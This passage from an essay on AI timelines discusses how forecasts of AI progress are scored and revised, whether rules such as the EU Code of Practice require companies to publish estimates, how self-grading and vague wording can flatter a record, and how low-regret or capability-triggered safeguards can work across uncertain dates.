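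By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The forecasters use these grades to revise their predicted dates. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI would become a better programmer than a leading company's entire engineering staff in mid-2027, and one forecaster moved his own forecast a month earlier as a result.

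In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that also called AGI by 2027 plausible. On one public scorecard, three of the essay's eight main predictions were on track by mid-2026, one was wrong and four were undecided. Investment in AI had grown even faster than Aschenbrenner expected. He had also predicted that openly available models would fade, but the best of them were only months behind the leading companies' models.

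Even forecasters who expect rapid progress can underestimate it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines, picked an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task that year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. She scored her predictions in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead, while no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

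Forecasters also change their predictions in response to the news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) finds that almost all the forecasters it tracks who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A company that adopted outsiders' dates would have had to revise its plans in opposite directions within about a year. It could instead ask both groups for probabilities and prepare for the whole range.

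### Whether any rule requires forecasts

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring predictions. Companies that sign it agree to estimate, where possible, when their models will exceed the highest level of risk any of them has reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they have to explain their assumptions. A sample company policy by METR (2025), based mainly on the Code, includes a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

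CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, so a company may choose another way. Signatories must send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full, and the Code doesn't require them to score their estimates later. The estimates concern dangerous abilities, so a company doesn't have to predict when it will solve a safety problem such as jailbreaks.

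OpenAI has asked the US Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to develop standards for independent assessments that would keep policymakers informed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the metrics for this do not exist yet and would take years to develop.

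OpenAI's proposal is about measuring progress, but better measurements would also help forecasters. Epoch AI thinks respondents to the 2025 survey predicted test scores better than real-world effects partly because they had more data on test scores. OpenAI argues that the public needs to understand how much research AI does inside companies, and figures on this would be especially useful.

### How a good score can mislead

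Forecasters can improve their Brier scores by adding easy questions. Brundage gave a 95% chance that there would be no human-level AI by the end of 2017 and a 90% chance that no person would defeat the Go program AlphaGo, and he later called both predictions freebies. Without them, his score would rise to about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A company that grades its own safety goals is similarly tempted to choose ones it has nearly finished. Outsiders can reduce the problem by choosing the questions or by comparing the company's score with other people's on the same questions.

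When a prediction is worded vaguely, people can argue afterwards about whether it came true. Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI then proved results that seemed important enough, but several people told her that it couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. She decided that AI had met the prediction "in spirit". *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), part of the annual State of AI Report that investors and researchers read, includes a prediction that reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

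The same publication has a good public record in other respects, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. But its editors grade themselves, sometimes generously. In 2021 they predicted that a small image model would match the best existing accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They counted this as a hit when a model reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. OpenAI also grades its own research intern, so its grading could be generous too.

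Honest graders can reach different results from the same evidence. When the AI Futures Project averaged its 15 individual predictions instead of its categories, the pace for 2025 rose from about 65% to 75%, because nearly half of the predictions concerned compute. The group gave a higher grade in August after dropping some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so progress may not explain all of the increase. An outside assessment from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was even more favourable, placing the world only about a month behind the scenario.

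Secrecy is harder to fix. Anthropic removes parts of its roadmap before publication to protect its technology and avoid helping attackers, though full-time employees, the board and the trust that oversees the company can read the whole text. Companies also have good commercial reasons to keep secret when they expect a new ability to arrive. They could still give a sealed forecast to an outside body, which would publish it after the predicted date had passed.

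### Plans that work for more than one date

Some decisions don't need an accurate date. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and the danger it guards against will arrive in either 18 months or five years. Starting now wastes an amount C if the later date is right, and waiting causes a loss L if the earlier one is. If p is the probability of the earlier date, starting now is better when

pL > (1 − p)C.

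If the loss would be 20 times the waste, it makes sense to start whenever the probability p is above 1/21, or about 5%. People who put p at 10% and at 60% can then agree to start, even if they still disagree about the date.

"Low-regret" policies are worth having even if AI develops more slowly than expected. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The next month, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) offered 23 low-regret recommendations.

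A company can also tie safeguards to what its models can do instead of to dates. Anthropic's roadmap does this for biological and chemical weapons. If the company finds that a model could significantly help expert teams cause a catastrophe worse than COVID-19, it will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Such a plan works however fast AI advances, if the tests give clear results and the company has already built the safeguard.

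The second condition makes dates matter again, because large security projects take a long time. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. But its broadest security goal, to protect its models and their training against theft and tampering, is not due until July 2027.
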